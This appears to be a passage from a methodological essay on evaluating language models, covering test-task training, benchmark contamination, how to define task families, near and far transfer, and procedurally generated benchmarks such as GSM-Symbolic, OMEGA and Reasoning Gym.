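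Leaked test questions could also have produced the newer models' lead. The researchers checked this with two benchmarks on which newer models had no significant lead: ARC, which has school science questions, and HellaSwag, which tests the ability to choose the most likely continuation of a passage. For both, the experimenter usually computes the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question and takes the most probable as its choice, so the options never appear together in the prompt. When the researchers kept the same questions and answers but listed the four options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Switching MMLU to the method usually used for ARC and HellaSwag cut the newer models' lead on it from 7 points to under one.

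So most of the MMLU lead came from skill at multiple choice. This matters for elicitation studies because a small model that scores no better than chance may still have some of the knowledge being tested. The older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about the compute of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, but after 64,000 practice questions they did so at about the compute of a 410-million-parameter model.

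### What the adjustment assumes

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also make a causal claim, that newer models do better because they have trained more on the test task. Let T be the amount of such training, which nobody can observe. Leaving out some constants, they assume that

A = f(C) + ψN + γT + ε

where f(C) is the contribution of compute, ψ is the direct effect of being a newer model, and γ is the effect of each unit of test-task training. Fine-tuning every model on the same data is supposed to set T to a common value t. Accuracy afterwards is

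A′ = f(C) + ψN + γt + ε′

so any lead that newer models still have must be ψ. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives γ(T − t) plus noise, so the part of the lead that disappears is the part that came through T. The researchers estimate this part at 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K, and the direct effect at −0.4 and 0.0.

For this to work, practice through fine-tuning has to have the same effect as practice during pretraining. Practice also has to saturate. If more practice always helped, newer models would keep their head start and T would still be unequal. The researchers treat older models catching up as some evidence of saturation, which is a little circular because they also want to explain the catching up. The direct effect on GSM8K has a standard error of 3.2 points, so newer models could be better or worse by about six points.

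I find the GSM8K result much harder to interpret than the MMLU one.

Training on 600,000 mathematics problems is enough to teach a model how to solve them, not just remind it of the format. The scores would have converged in the same way if newer models had learned to reason through such problems in pretraining and older ones had then learned it from this extra training. The adjustment shows that the models reach the same level after the same practice, but it doesn't show that they began with the same ability, which is what an elicitation study is meant to establish.

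### Fine-tuning every model before the test

Members of the same group later made this adjustment into a general method in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026). For each of 24 benchmarks, they fine-tuned 61 models on the benchmark's training set before testing them. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well the benchmarks' rankings agreed. For two benchmarks, τ is the share of model pairs they rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. Fine-tuning raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on an average of 88% of model pairs instead of 76%.

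The researchers excluded six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to help over a fifth of the models, and this may make the agreement look stronger than it is. But the models' rankings after fine-tuning correlated strongly with how well they had predicted ordinary text before it (τ = 0.78), so the agreement is probably not just a product of the fine-tuning. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, tuning before testing gives competing developers a single stable set of strategies, and that the resulting leaderboard ranks models by their underlying quality.

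But the choice of practice data can change the outcome. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its score on MATH-500 varied by over 16 points depending on the source. Their alternative starts with reinforcement learning and needs only one example with an answer. The model then trains on the benchmark's own questions without their answers, and earns a reward when its answer matches the majority of its own samples.

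Wang and Heckel applied this to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions had led by 27 points on average, and the lead nearly vanished. Models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, kept an advantage. The 27-point figure comes from the original papers, so differences in test set-up may account for some of the lead. The training also used the test questions, so they were no longer held out, although accuracy was almost the same on a half of MATH-500 that the training skipped. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are gains in familiarity. That follows only if their own reinforcement learning made the base model familiar with the task without teaching it to reason.

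### Datasets from before and after the training data

Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, used dataset release dates to look for practised families. They define task contamination as the presence of examples of a task in the pretraining data, whether or not they come from the test set. They tested 12 models, including five from the GPT-3 series, on 16 classification datasets, and checked whether each model beat the majority baseline (the score for always giving the most common label). In 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairs, the dataset was released before the model's training data was collected, and in the other 56 it was released afterwards. Models beat the baseline significantly more often in the first group.

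Li and Flanigan checked whether later datasets were simply harder. After removing tasks known to be difficult for language models, they found no correlation between a dataset's release year and the accuracy of conventionally fine-tuned models. More persuasive evidence comes from the GPT-3 series, where scores rose from one version to the next on datasets from before 2021 but fell on later ones. A general improvement at following instructions should have raised both.

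Their most quoted figure comes from the 51 of 56 later combinations in which the researchers could not get the model to produce examples of the task. The model significantly beat the baseline in only one of them. But at least 21 of the 51 involve models without instruction tuning, which cannot follow a request for examples. The open models also stayed near the baseline on the older datasets, so their failure on newer ones is weak evidence for any conclusion. All 12 models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figure cannot be assumed to hold for current ones.

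A dataset with a late release date can still test an old task. NLI4Wills, one of the later datasets, appeared in 2022 and tests entailment in legal wills, but Li and Flanigan's list includes an entailment dataset from 2009. A model could have practised entailment on years of web text written before NLI4Wills. Whether that counts as practice at the same task depends on whether the task is defined as entailment in general or as entailment in legal wills.

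### The problem of grain

Consider the sum 57 + 26 in base 8, where each column carries at eight instead of ten. Seven plus six is thirteen, or one eight and five, so the solver writes 5 and carries 1. Five plus two plus one is eight, which is written 10 in base 8, so the answer is 105. Suppose a model has trained on millions of decimal sums and on nothing in base 8.

| Family to which the item belongs | Has the model practised this family? |
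|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Yes |
| Multi-digit addition | Yes |
| Addition in base 8 | No |

The item and the training data are the same in every row. A new item always counts as unseen if the family is defined narrowly enough, and never does if the family is as wide as "answering questions". An experimenter who wants to report success on an unseen task can therefore usually choose a definition that makes the report true. Studies often choose one without discussing it. The Olmo 3 study, for example, treats a benchmark as the family when it uses the label "shallow generalization".

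### Drawing families by surface form

One could group items into families by similar wording or layout. The ARC and HellaSwag experiment is good evidence for this, because changing only the layout gave newer models a lead of more than ten points. A rule based on solution method would have treated both versions of each question as the same task.

In *The Right Time Matters*, He, Ding and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that tasks are human inventions and that a model only processes individual examples. They instruction-tuned a Llama 2 model on 1,600 tasks and tracked its loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the reference answers) on 255 others. The loss dropped suddenly when the model reached training examples very similar to the test examples. Putting the most similar examples first, whatever their task, made the loss fall sooner. The researchers concluded that generalization to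 unseen tasks depends on similarity between individual examples.

Loss can overstate improvement here, though, since a model can lower it by matching the style and length of the reference answers without solving more problems. Similarly worded problems can also require different methods. "What is 57 + 26?" and "What is 57 + 26 in base 8?" are almost the same text, but the answers are 83 and 105. Conversely, a story about 57 red and 26 blue marbles looks like neither question but involves the same decimal sum as the first.

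### Drawing families by solution method

Grouping by method handles the marbles example correctly. It also matches what teachers mean by a topic, and an experimenter can write the rule down before running any model. Using it, both 2021 groups would have asked what a solver does in an entailment problem, and so would have noticed paraphrase detection.

Most problems have several solutions. A model can add in base 8 by carrying at eight, or it can convert both numbers to decimal, add them and convert back. The second method is mostly decimal addition plus two conversions, all of which web text explains at length. A correct answer doesn't reveal which method the model used. Carrying at eight and carrying at ten could also count as two methods or as one method with a different number in it, depending on how finely methods are divided. They are one method for a person who understands why carrying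 works, but may well be two for someone who memorised the decimal tables. So the grouping depends on what the learner already understands, which is what the experimenter was trying to find out.

### Drawing families by measured transfer

A third approach lets the learner decide. Two tasks belong together if practising one helps with the other. The idea is older than language models: Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, trained networks on related tasks in parallel so that what they learned for one could help with the others, and Thrun and O'Sullivan (1996), in *Discovering Structure in Multiple Learning Tasks*, sought methods that could work out for themselves which tasks were related. One simple measure of transfer from task A to task B is

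transfer(A → B) = score on B after practice on A and then n items of B − score on B after the n items alone

Both versions of the model can learn the format of B from the n items. If a model scores 30% on base-8 sums after ten examples, and 70% when 200 decimal sums come before those ten, the transfer is 40 percentage points.

This measure can reveal unexpected relationships between tasks. For the models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied, multiple-choice questions formed one family regardless of subject. Practice on multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks closed the gap on ARC and HellaSwag, even though, as Wang and Heckel note, much of that material was reading comprehension.

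But transfer need not be symmetric. Long division involves multiplying at every step, so practising it also improves multiplication, but practising multiplication helps much less with long division. Transfer is also a matter of degree, so someone has to choose how large a gain puts two tasks in the same family. A model that already scores 98% on task B can gain at most two points from practice on task A, however similar the tasks are. Transfer also depends on earlier training, as it did in the experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, so the same two tasks can belong to one family for one model and to separate families for another.

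For elicitation studies there is a further problem, which seems to me decisive against using transfer alone.

 

If the practised family is defined as everything that the practice improves, the effect of the assistance can never extend beyond it, so an experiment can't test whether it does. Experimenters can avoid this circularity by defining the family beforehand from transfer measured on a different model, but they must then assume that the two models group tasks in the same way.

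Solution method is therefore the best basis for deciding what to withhold, because an experimenter can fix it in advance and others can dispute it. Format and measured transfer work better as checks. Testing each item in two layouts shows how much of a gain comes from familiarity with the format, and measuring transfer on another model can reveal a related task that the experimenter forgot to withhold. The write-up should then state how the held-out task differs from practised ones, for example "addition in base 8, for a model that has practised decimal addition" rather than "an unseen task".

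## Near and far transfer for models trained on the web

A description such as "addition in base 8, for a model that has practised decimal addition" shows how two tasks differ, but not by how much. Psychologists call the two ends of this scale near and far transfer. Near transfer means applying what one has learned to a task much like the practised one, as a driver does in a rented car. Far transfer means applying it to a task that looks quite different, as when a chess player plans a budget by thinking several moves ahead. In an elicitation study, a transfer task is one that the experimenter leaves out of the assistance and uses afterwards to test how far the effect of the assistance extends.

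### Transfer in people

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles and told them the true area after every guess. All but one then improved more on areas shaped like the practised ones than on areas of other shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task probably improves another only where the two share identical elements. For example, a person might judge a circle by comparing it with a familiar rectangle of 49 square centimetres, which makes the memory of that rectangle an element of both tasks. They also inferred that the benefit always disappears once a task differs enough from the practised one, and that this happens sooner than people had supposed.

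The theory is hard to apply because it doesn't specify what counts as an element. An element could be the digit 4 or the habit of working one column at a time, so the problem of grain applies to elements too.

Thorndike and Woodworth noted that their experiments measured how well people did a new task but not how quickly they could learn it, and that practice might speed up learning without immediately improving performance. Campione and Brown (1985), in *Dynamic assessment*, took up a method that can detect this. The tester gives a child who is stuck prewritten hints, each more explicit than the last, until the child can solve the problem. The tester then sets near, far and very far transfer problems and counts how many hints the child needs.

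Suppose a child has practised letter series such as A M B M C M, where the next letter is D. In a near problem, both alternating letters might advance (A M B N C O), and in a far one, the series might run backwards through the alphabet (Z M Y M X M). In a very far problem, the child might have to decode a message in which every letter stands for its neighbour in the alphabet. Two children who both fail to decode the message would get the same mark on an ordinary test, but one may need a single hint to solve it and the other may need six.

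An experimenter can use the same procedure with a language model by adding hints to the prompt one at a time. The last hints usually reveal the method, so a model that needs all of them has not transferred much.

In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) blamed the long dispute over far transfer on researchers for comparing "apples and oranges". One study would change the subject matter, another would change the setting, and both would report on "far transfer". They argued that a single effect size for far transfer makes no sense, and proposed nine dimensions of distance. Three describe the content people transfer and six describe the context, but not all nine apply to a language model.

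| Dimension | For a person | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A fixed procedure or a general principle | Applies unchanged |
| Performance change | Speed, accuracy or choice of approach | Applies, with tokens used in place of time |
| Memory demands | Whether the person has to think of the method unaided | Applies: the prompt may or may not name the method |
| Knowledge domain | Physics or economics | Applies unchanged |
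| Physical context | Classroom or workshop | Means almost nothing |
| Temporal context | The next day or the next year | Means nothing while the weights stay the same |
| Functional context | Schoolwork or play | Applies in part: an exam question or a user's request |
| Social context | Alone or in a group | Applies in part: one model or several working together |
| Modality | Writing, speech or practical work | Applies: text, images or code, and multiple choice or open answers |

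Changes in place and time account for much of what makes transfer hard for people, who may forget a school lesson by the time they need it in a shop. A model with fixed weights doesn't forget over time, although further training can make it forget. Model studies should pay more attention to memory demands, such as whether the model has to recall for itself which method to use. A prompt that contains the words "use long division" removes one of the hardest parts of transfer, which is noticing that an old method applies.

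### Two distances

A psychologist who teaches children a new skill can measure how far a transfer task is from the lesson. The children's earlier experience also matters, but the psychologist can ask the school what it has taught or choose a skill that eight-year-olds almost never encounter. For a language model, the lesson is the assistance it receives after training on trillions of tokens, which may already include lessons on the transfer task.

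A transfer task t therefore has two distances. If d(a, t) is some measure of the distance between a training item a and the task, they are

d_A(t) = the smallest d(a, t) over all items a in the assistance

d_P(t) = the smallest d(a, t) over all items a in pretraining

As before, "pretraining" means everything the model was trained on before the experiment. The experimenter can at least estimate d_A, but d_P depends on data that few people have seen. Tasks can get steadily farther from the assistance without getting any farther from pretraining.

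Suppose an experimenter fine-tunes a model on several hundred long divisions written out in English, such as 278 ÷ 12. Twelve goes into 27 twice, which leaves 3. Bringing down the 8 makes 38, and twelve goes into 38 three times, which leaves 2. The answer is 23, remainder 2. The experimenter then tests the model on five transfer tasks. The distances in the table are judgments for a model trained on ordinary web data.

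| Transfer task | Example | Distance from the assistance | Distance from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | 4,911 ÷ 37 | Very small | Very small |
| Word problem | A farmer packs 415 eggs in boxes of 12. How many eggs are left over? | Small: the model has to notice that it should divide | Very small: Janet's ducks have many relatives |
| French | The egg problem in French | Moderate: the fine-tuning was all in English | Small: French schools teach division too |
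| Polynomial division | (2x² + 7x + 8) ÷ (x + 2) | Large in appearance, small in method | Small: algebra textbooks explain it |
| Invented rewriting game | Start with 14 stars. Keep deleting four stars and adding a dot until fewer than four stars remain. | Large in appearance, disputable in method | Unknown: the rules are new, but puzzles about rewriting strings are not |

Polynomial division shows how much the two distances can differ. To divide 2x² + 7x + 8 by x + 2, first divide 2x² by x to get 2x. Subtracting 2x² + 4x leaves 3x, and bringing down the 8 makes 3x + 8. x goes into 3x three times, and subtracting 3x + 6 leaves 2, so the answer is 2x + 3, remainder 2. Setting x to 10 turns the problem into 278 ÷ 12. A child who had only just learned long division and worked this out alone would have generalized remarkably far. A model that improves on polynomials after the same lesson may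 have done so too, or it may have already learned polynomial division from textbooks, and the fine-tuning may only have trained it to write out every step.

The rewriting game ends with three dots and two stars, because 14 divided by 4 is 3, remainder 2. A model that uses this fact can divide to get the answer, so for that model the game is close to the assistance. Another model might delete the stars four at a time, as instructed, and use nothing from the fine-tuning except perhaps practice at working through many steps. As with addition in base 8, the distance depends on the solver's method. To make the game reliably distant from long division, its rules would have to offer no such shortcut.

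Published "near" and "far" labels can also mean different things for people and models. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) tested adults, children aged seven to nine and four language models on letter puzzles. In one puzzle, a b changes to a c, and the solver must change g h in the same way (to g i). The researchers then used the same rules in puzzles with the Greek alphabet, which they called near transfer, and with an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols, which they called far transfer.

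Adults scored 88% with Latin letters, 91% with Greek letters and 89% with symbols. Children scored 62%, 66% and 67%. All four models scored lower with Greek letters than with Latin ones, and lower still with symbols. GPT-4o fell from 85% to 63% to 48%, and Llama 3.1 405B fell from 79% to 74% to 27%.

The children had probably never used the Greek alphabet, but the models could already list its letters in order, so the researchers wrote them for the models as "alpha", "beta" and so on. The order of the symbols was presumably absent from pretraining. Since the rules were the same in all three alphabets, the models' large drop on symbols fits the explanation that their performance depends on distance from the pretraining data rather than from the practised puzzles.

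Not knowing the order of the symbols can't fully explain the lower scores. When asked for the next or previous symbol in the list, Claude 3.5 did about as well as it did with Latin letters, yet its score on the puzzles still fell from 68% to 46%. The models were also limited to ten tokens per answer, which left no room to work through the puzzle. They date from 2024, and newer models that reason at length may have no trouble with these puzzles.

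### Counting new combinations

People can disagree about distances judged by eye, as in the long-division table, so several groups have tried to measure them. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers et al., 2020) treats a question as a compound of simpler parts, called atoms. A good test of whether a model can recombine what it knows should use familiar atoms in unfamiliar compounds.

Suppose the training set has two questions in equal numbers, "Who directed *Alien*?" and "Who edited *Psycho*?", and the test set has "Who edited *Alien*?" and "Who directed *Psycho*?". Every verb and every film is equally common in both sets, but the sets have no whole question in common. To measure this, Keysers and colleagues compared the frequency p of each compound in the training set with its frequency q in the test set:

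compound divergence = 1 − Σ p^0.1 q^0.9

The sum runs over all compounds. The divergence is 0 if the two sets have identical frequencies and 1 if they share no compounds, as in the film example. The researchers calculated atom divergence the same way, but with both exponents set to 0.5, and kept it close to 0.

Because the exponent on p is small, compound divergence depends much more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often. If the two test questions together made up 10% of the training set, the divergence would fall from 1 to 0.21. At only 0.1%, it would still fall to 0.50. This suits a model trained on the web, because the model may learn a combination from a few occurrences.

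Keysers and colleagues built a dataset of questions about films and other subjects, and trained three kinds of neural network on it from scratch. On a random split, all three answered more than 95% of the test questions correctly. When the researchers split the same data to make compound divergence between the training and test sets as high as possible, all three scored below 20%. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as divergence rose, which supports using divergence to measure how far a test set is from the training set.

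The method works because a program generated the questions from a known list of rules, so the researchers could count every atom and compound. Web text has no such list, so an experimenter could use compound divergence to measure how far a set of generated transfer tasks is from generated assistance, but not how far it is from the pretraining data.

### Similarity to the training corpus

Another approach is to compare the transfer task with pretraining text directly. Many researchers had assumed that models do better on tasks that resemble their pretraining data. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) tested this assumption in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, using models whose data is public. Their six measures of similarity included differences in word-pair frequency, cosine similarity between embeddings, and how well a model predicted the task's text.

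The assumption held when the task stayed the same and only the language changed. The researchers took posts from two online forums, one about bicycles and one about theoretical computer science, and asked a model trained mostly on English text which forum each post came from. The model did better in English than in six other languages, whose token frequencies were much further from those of the pretraining data. Translating a larger share of each post generally lowered the model's score.

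The relationship between similarity and score did not hold across different tasks. On a set of varied multiple-choice tasks, none of the 30 correlations between the two was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Individual questions were also no easier when a pretraining document closely resembled them. Which tasks were most similar to the corpus depended on which of the six measures was used.

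These null results are weaker evidence than they look. With fewer than 20 tasks and such a strict correction, a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.7 in magnitude to be significant. The largest, −0.67 between the difference in word pairs and the score of an instruction-tuned model, was in the expected direction and just below that threshold. Yauney and colleagues also acknowledge that all the tasks may have been so close to the pretraining data that the remaining differences hardly mattered. They tested no model above 7 billion parameters.

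Their small demonstration is more persuasive than the correlations. They took posts from the same kind of forum data and asked whether each had been posted before or after noon. The text was as close to the pretraining data as before, but accuracy was no better than guessing. Measuring similarity of wording cannot detect a change like this, because the difficulty comes from the question rather than the posts.

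Similarity is more useful at the top of the scale. Spiesberger and colleagues checked close matches between Olmo 3's training data and two coding benchmarks. They found that 60% to 85% of the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were semantic duplicates by their broad definition, compared with almost none of the least similar pairs they sampled. An embedding search can therefore find training texts that make a task near, but among tasks with no close matches, lower similarity is not good evidence that a task is farther from the training data.

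The forum experiment suggests that an elicitation study should compare versions of one task that differ in a single respect. If a fine-tuned model can solve the egg problem in English but not in French, the arithmetic can't be the reason it fails in French.

### OMEGA's three axes

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which a mathematics problem can go beyond those a model has practised, instead of using one number for distance. It adapts them from the philosopher Margaret Boden's classification of creativity. The benchmark generates problems from 40 templates, each built around one solution strategy, so researchers can train a model on some strategies and difficulty levels and withhold others.

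Exploratory generalization means using a practised method on harder problems of the same type. For example, a model might practise counting the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon, then have to count them in a twelve-sided figure.

Compositional generalization means combining skills that the model has practised separately. For example, a model is trained to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, in separate problems, the roots of a polynomial. It is then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

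Transformative generalization means giving up the practised method because it no longer works well. A training problem is to count the five-letter words that can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's. Splitting into cases by the number of c's gives 40 + 60 + 30 = 130. The test problem is to count the words of length n that can be formed from n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Counting all 3ⁿ strings and subtracting the three that would need n copies of one letter is much easier than casework here, and gives 3ⁿ − 3.

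For each experiment, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems. The exploratory results varied by subject. After training on the two easiest levels of logic-grid puzzles, the model's accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at those levels and 53 at the next. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. On greatest common divisors, a model trained on levels 1 to 4 scored 3% at level 5, the same as before training.

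A drop in accuracy on harder problems does not by itself show that the method failed to transfer. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it will finish a 20-step problem correctly 82% of the time and a 100-step problem only 37% of the time. Sun and colleagues studied this in the much larger DeepSeek-R1, using problems about the rank of a matrix. As the matrices grew, the model's individual calculations did not become less accurate, but calculation fell from about 65% of its written reasoning to under 40%, and guesses about the answer took up more of it. Arithmetic errors were therefore not the main cause of at least some of the failures, though the model may have known the method and cut its working short.

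Reinforcement learning greatly improved many of the separate skills (one rose nearly 70 points from 13%), but problems that combined two skills usually improved by 6 points or less. The example with greatest common divisors and polynomial roots did not improve, and the two largest gains were 7.5 and 15 points. When the researchers retrained the model with related skills in place of one or both of the practised ones, the gains shrank or vanished. This control suggests that the improvement came from those particular skills rather than from general practice at mathematics.

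Accuracy on the transformative problems mostly stayed near zero. It rose by 10 points on one set, but the model's reasoning showed that it was still using the old method and had solved only the easy cases.

All of these distances are measured from the assistance, which in OMEGA is reinforcement learning. OMEGA's "new" strategies are new relative to that training, but one of them, counting everything and subtracting the exceptions, is a standard topic in combinatorics textbooks. In one of the transformative tests, about matrix rank, the model scored 70% before the training and 30 points lower afterwards. The model could evidently already solve most of these problems, which were meant to require a new strategy, and training on familiar problems made it worse at them. Someone who saw only the score after training might have concluded that the problems were too different from anything the model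 knew.

The low scores on the other transformative tests are harder to interpret. The strategy may have been absent from pretraining, present but too rare for a small model to learn, or learned but not tried. OMEGA cannot distinguish these cases because Qwen2.5's training data is secret. Zhang, Neubig and Yue could measure both distances because they had generated all of their models' training data.

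### Whether anything is far

One might object that no task is far from the training data of a model trained on the web. Someone has written about nearly every school subject, game and profession, and a newly invented game borrows from existing ones. By this argument, "far transfer" for a language model can only mean transfer to tasks far from the assistance.

Much of this is true, which is a reason to distrust any claim of far transfer that cites only the assistance. But the web does not contain every combination of the things it describes. In the letter puzzles, invented symbols made more difference to the models than to the children, which should not have happened if all tasks were equally near. The puzzles themselves had not become harder, since people did equally well in every alphabet. This evidence comes from four models from 2024. If a later model solved the symbol puzzles, that would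 not show that they had become near, because the model might have learned to transfer farther.

A geometric objection leads to the opposite conclusion, that all transfer is far. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use a common definition of interpolation, in which a test point must lie inside the convex hull of the training points, meaning that it is a weighted average of them. In one dimension, the hull is the range from the smallest value to the largest, and most new points fall inside it, but in many dimensions a new point nearly always falls outside the hull.

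For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the number needed before new points usually fall inside the hull grows roughly as 2^(d/2) / d. That is about 10 trillion points for 100 dimensions and more than 10^147 for 1,000. Text embeddings often have thousands of dimensions, so practically every test item is an extrapolation by this definition.

The geometric argument is correct, but it does not help distinguish near tasks from far ones. A lightly reworded copy of Janet's duck problem would also fall outside the hull, although a model that had memorised the original could answer it at once. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that this kind of extrapolation is a poor guide to how well a model generalises. A measure for transfer tasks has to place the reworded duck problem closer to the training data than the rewriting game.

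A more practical objection is that far transfer doesn't matter. If developers train a model on every common task, it can be very useful without solving problems unlike those it was trained on. Someone who needs help with a spreadsheet doesn't care whether the model was trained on a thousand similar ones.

This seems right for single, common tasks. It is less convincing for long projects, which may include a few unusual steps. Suppose training covers the tasks that make up 95% of all the steps in some line of work. If the steps of a project were independent, a 20-step project would have a 36% chance (0.95^20) of containing only covered steps. This figure may overstate the problem, since the model may still manage the other steps by near transfer. Developers can also keep adding tasks to the training.

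But the objection is about usefulness, and an elicitation study has a different aim. To learn how several hundred examples of long division changed a model, an experimenter has to find out whether the model could divide polynomials before it saw them, even if its later users don't need to know.

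## Procedurally generated tasks and invented rule systems

An experimenter who can't search a model's training data can instead write tasks that are very unlikely to be in it. A computer program can generate millions of such tasks. The experimenter can also change the rules of a familiar task or invent a new system of rules. These methods differ considerably in how much of the task is new.

### How a generator works

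Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print a typical template, based on a GSM8K problem. A cook peels a certain number of shrimps a minute (N1) and sautés a batch of N2 shrimps in T minutes, and the solver has to work out how long she needs for a given total. The generator draws N1 from 4 to 15, N2 from the multiples of five between 20 and 50, T from 5 to 20, and the total from the multiples of ten between 60 and 200. It also picks a name and a food. It keeps the result only if N1 and N2 both divide the total, and computes the answer as

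total / N1 + (total / N2) × T

Suppose the generator draws 8, 40, 7 and 160. Peeling takes 160 / 8 = 20 minutes and the four batches of 40 take 4 × 7 = 28 minutes, so the answer is 48. An automatic checker then looks for 48 at the end of the model's response. If a task has many correct answers, such as different routes through a maze, the checker tests the response against the rules instead.

Generators usually have a difficulty setting too. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 generators with checkers, covering algebra, logic, graphs, games and other subjects. Their parameters can change a problem's difficulty (e.g. the number of nodes in a graph), its structure (e.g. the depth of a proof) or only its style (e.g. the names of variables).

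### What the number of instances proves

Consider expressions with five two-digit numbers, such as 47 × 12 − 83 + 26 × 91. There are 90 two-digit numbers and four choices for each of the four operators, so the number of possible expressions is

90⁵ × 4⁴ ≈ 1.5 × 10¹²

or about 1.5 trillion. A training corpus with a billion different expressions of this form would cover less than 0.07% of them. In a test of 1,000 expressions drawn at random, the expected number that had appeared in the corpus would be below one.

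This argument depends on a large space of instances, which not every template has. The shrimp template's four number slots can be filled in 20,160 ways, but by direct count only 2,096 of them satisfy both divisibility conditions. Among 50 versions drawn at random, there is about a 44% chance that at least two share all four numbers. Whether instances repeat depends on the settings, although Stojanovski and colleagues write that their method ensures that no two are identical. For a small template, a developer could generate every version in a second.

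As with ten-digit sums, a trillion expressions are too many for a model to have memorised all the answers, but it could still have memorised individual steps. The first operation in each expression combines two two-digit numbers, and there are only 32,400 such operations (90 × 90 × 4), few enough that web text could contain a large share of them. In the terms of Keysers and colleagues, the expressions are new compounds made of familiar atoms.

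### Generators as training data

A model may also have been trained on tasks from the generator itself. Stojanovski and colleagues built Reasoning Gym for reinforcement learning. *RLVE* (2025) describes 400 problem generators whose difficulty adapts to the model during training. Joint training on all of them raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.4 percentage points. *TRON* (2026) lists Reasoning Gym among several libraries that supply this kind of training, and adds 520 generators for visual problems. *Reasoning Core* (2026) uses such collections for supervised training, and mentions an established approach in which developers train a model on generated exercises before the main language data.

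Leaving one generator out of the training doesn't keep its puzzles unfamiliar either. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on several algebra tasks, and its accuracy on a withheld algebra task rose from 5% to 17%. Training on algorithmic tasks alone raised accuracy on algebra from 24% to 53%. Some of the improvement may come from practice at giving answers in the required form. Either way, the model would have an advantage on a "new" algebra generator.

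The safest assumption is that a model trained after a public puzzle library came out was trained on every puzzle type in it, unless the developer's published data shows otherwise. Fresh random numbers don't change this, so the experimenter has to change something else to make more of the task new.

| Method | Example | What stays familiar |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers and names | The shrimp problem with onions and other quantities | The wording and the whole method |
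| Changed rule | 57 + 26 in base 8 | The layout and most of the method |
| Invented words | Every plonk is a vark. No vark is a teb. Can a plonk be a teb? | The grammar and the logic |
| Invented rule system | A puzzle language with its own instructions | General skills such as following a specification, and perhaps the underlying method |

### New numbers and names

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) ran the best-known test of the mildest change. In *GSM-Symbolic*, they turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. A model that had memorised the originals should do worse on the new versions, and most of the 25 models they tested did. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 87% on the originals and 79% on the new versions, while GPT-4o's score fell only from 95% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing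 the names, which made little difference. The researchers hypothesised that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

The statistics don't support such a broad conclusion. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, tested each of the 25 models separately and found that three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. With only 100 original questions, the standard error for a model that scores 88% is about 3.2 percentage points, and generating more versions of those questions doesn't reduce it. Ivanova and colleagues found weak evidence of a general decline when they looked at families of models together. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a different test, but they accept that the results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

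The results table in *GSM-Symbolic* also appears to contain a copying error. For five models, it lists identical averages and standard deviations on the new problems for the base and instruction-tuned versions. Both versions of Llama 3 8B have 74.6 ± 2.94, for example, although they scored 61% and 74% on the original problems. The duplicated values affect two of the four significant differences that Ivanova and colleagues found, including the only improvement.

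Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, avoided the problem by rerunning 20 of the open models. Their statistical model gave each template its own baseline difficulty, because 50 versions of one problem are not independent. Performance changed significantly for eight of the 20 models, before any correction for the number of tests.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals. Ivanova and colleagues had noticed this in the one template that *GSM-Symbolic* prints in full, where the total number of toys is 62 in the original but at least 100 in every new version. They estimated that drawing the numbers from smaller ranges would raise Phi-3.5-mini's chance of correctly doing that template's arithmetic from 82% to 87%. The total decline for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, was only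 about six points on the benchmark. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer statistically significant in four of their eight models.

Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which they found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. Changing the numbers can therefore expose memorisation, but a lower score on its own is poor evidence of it.

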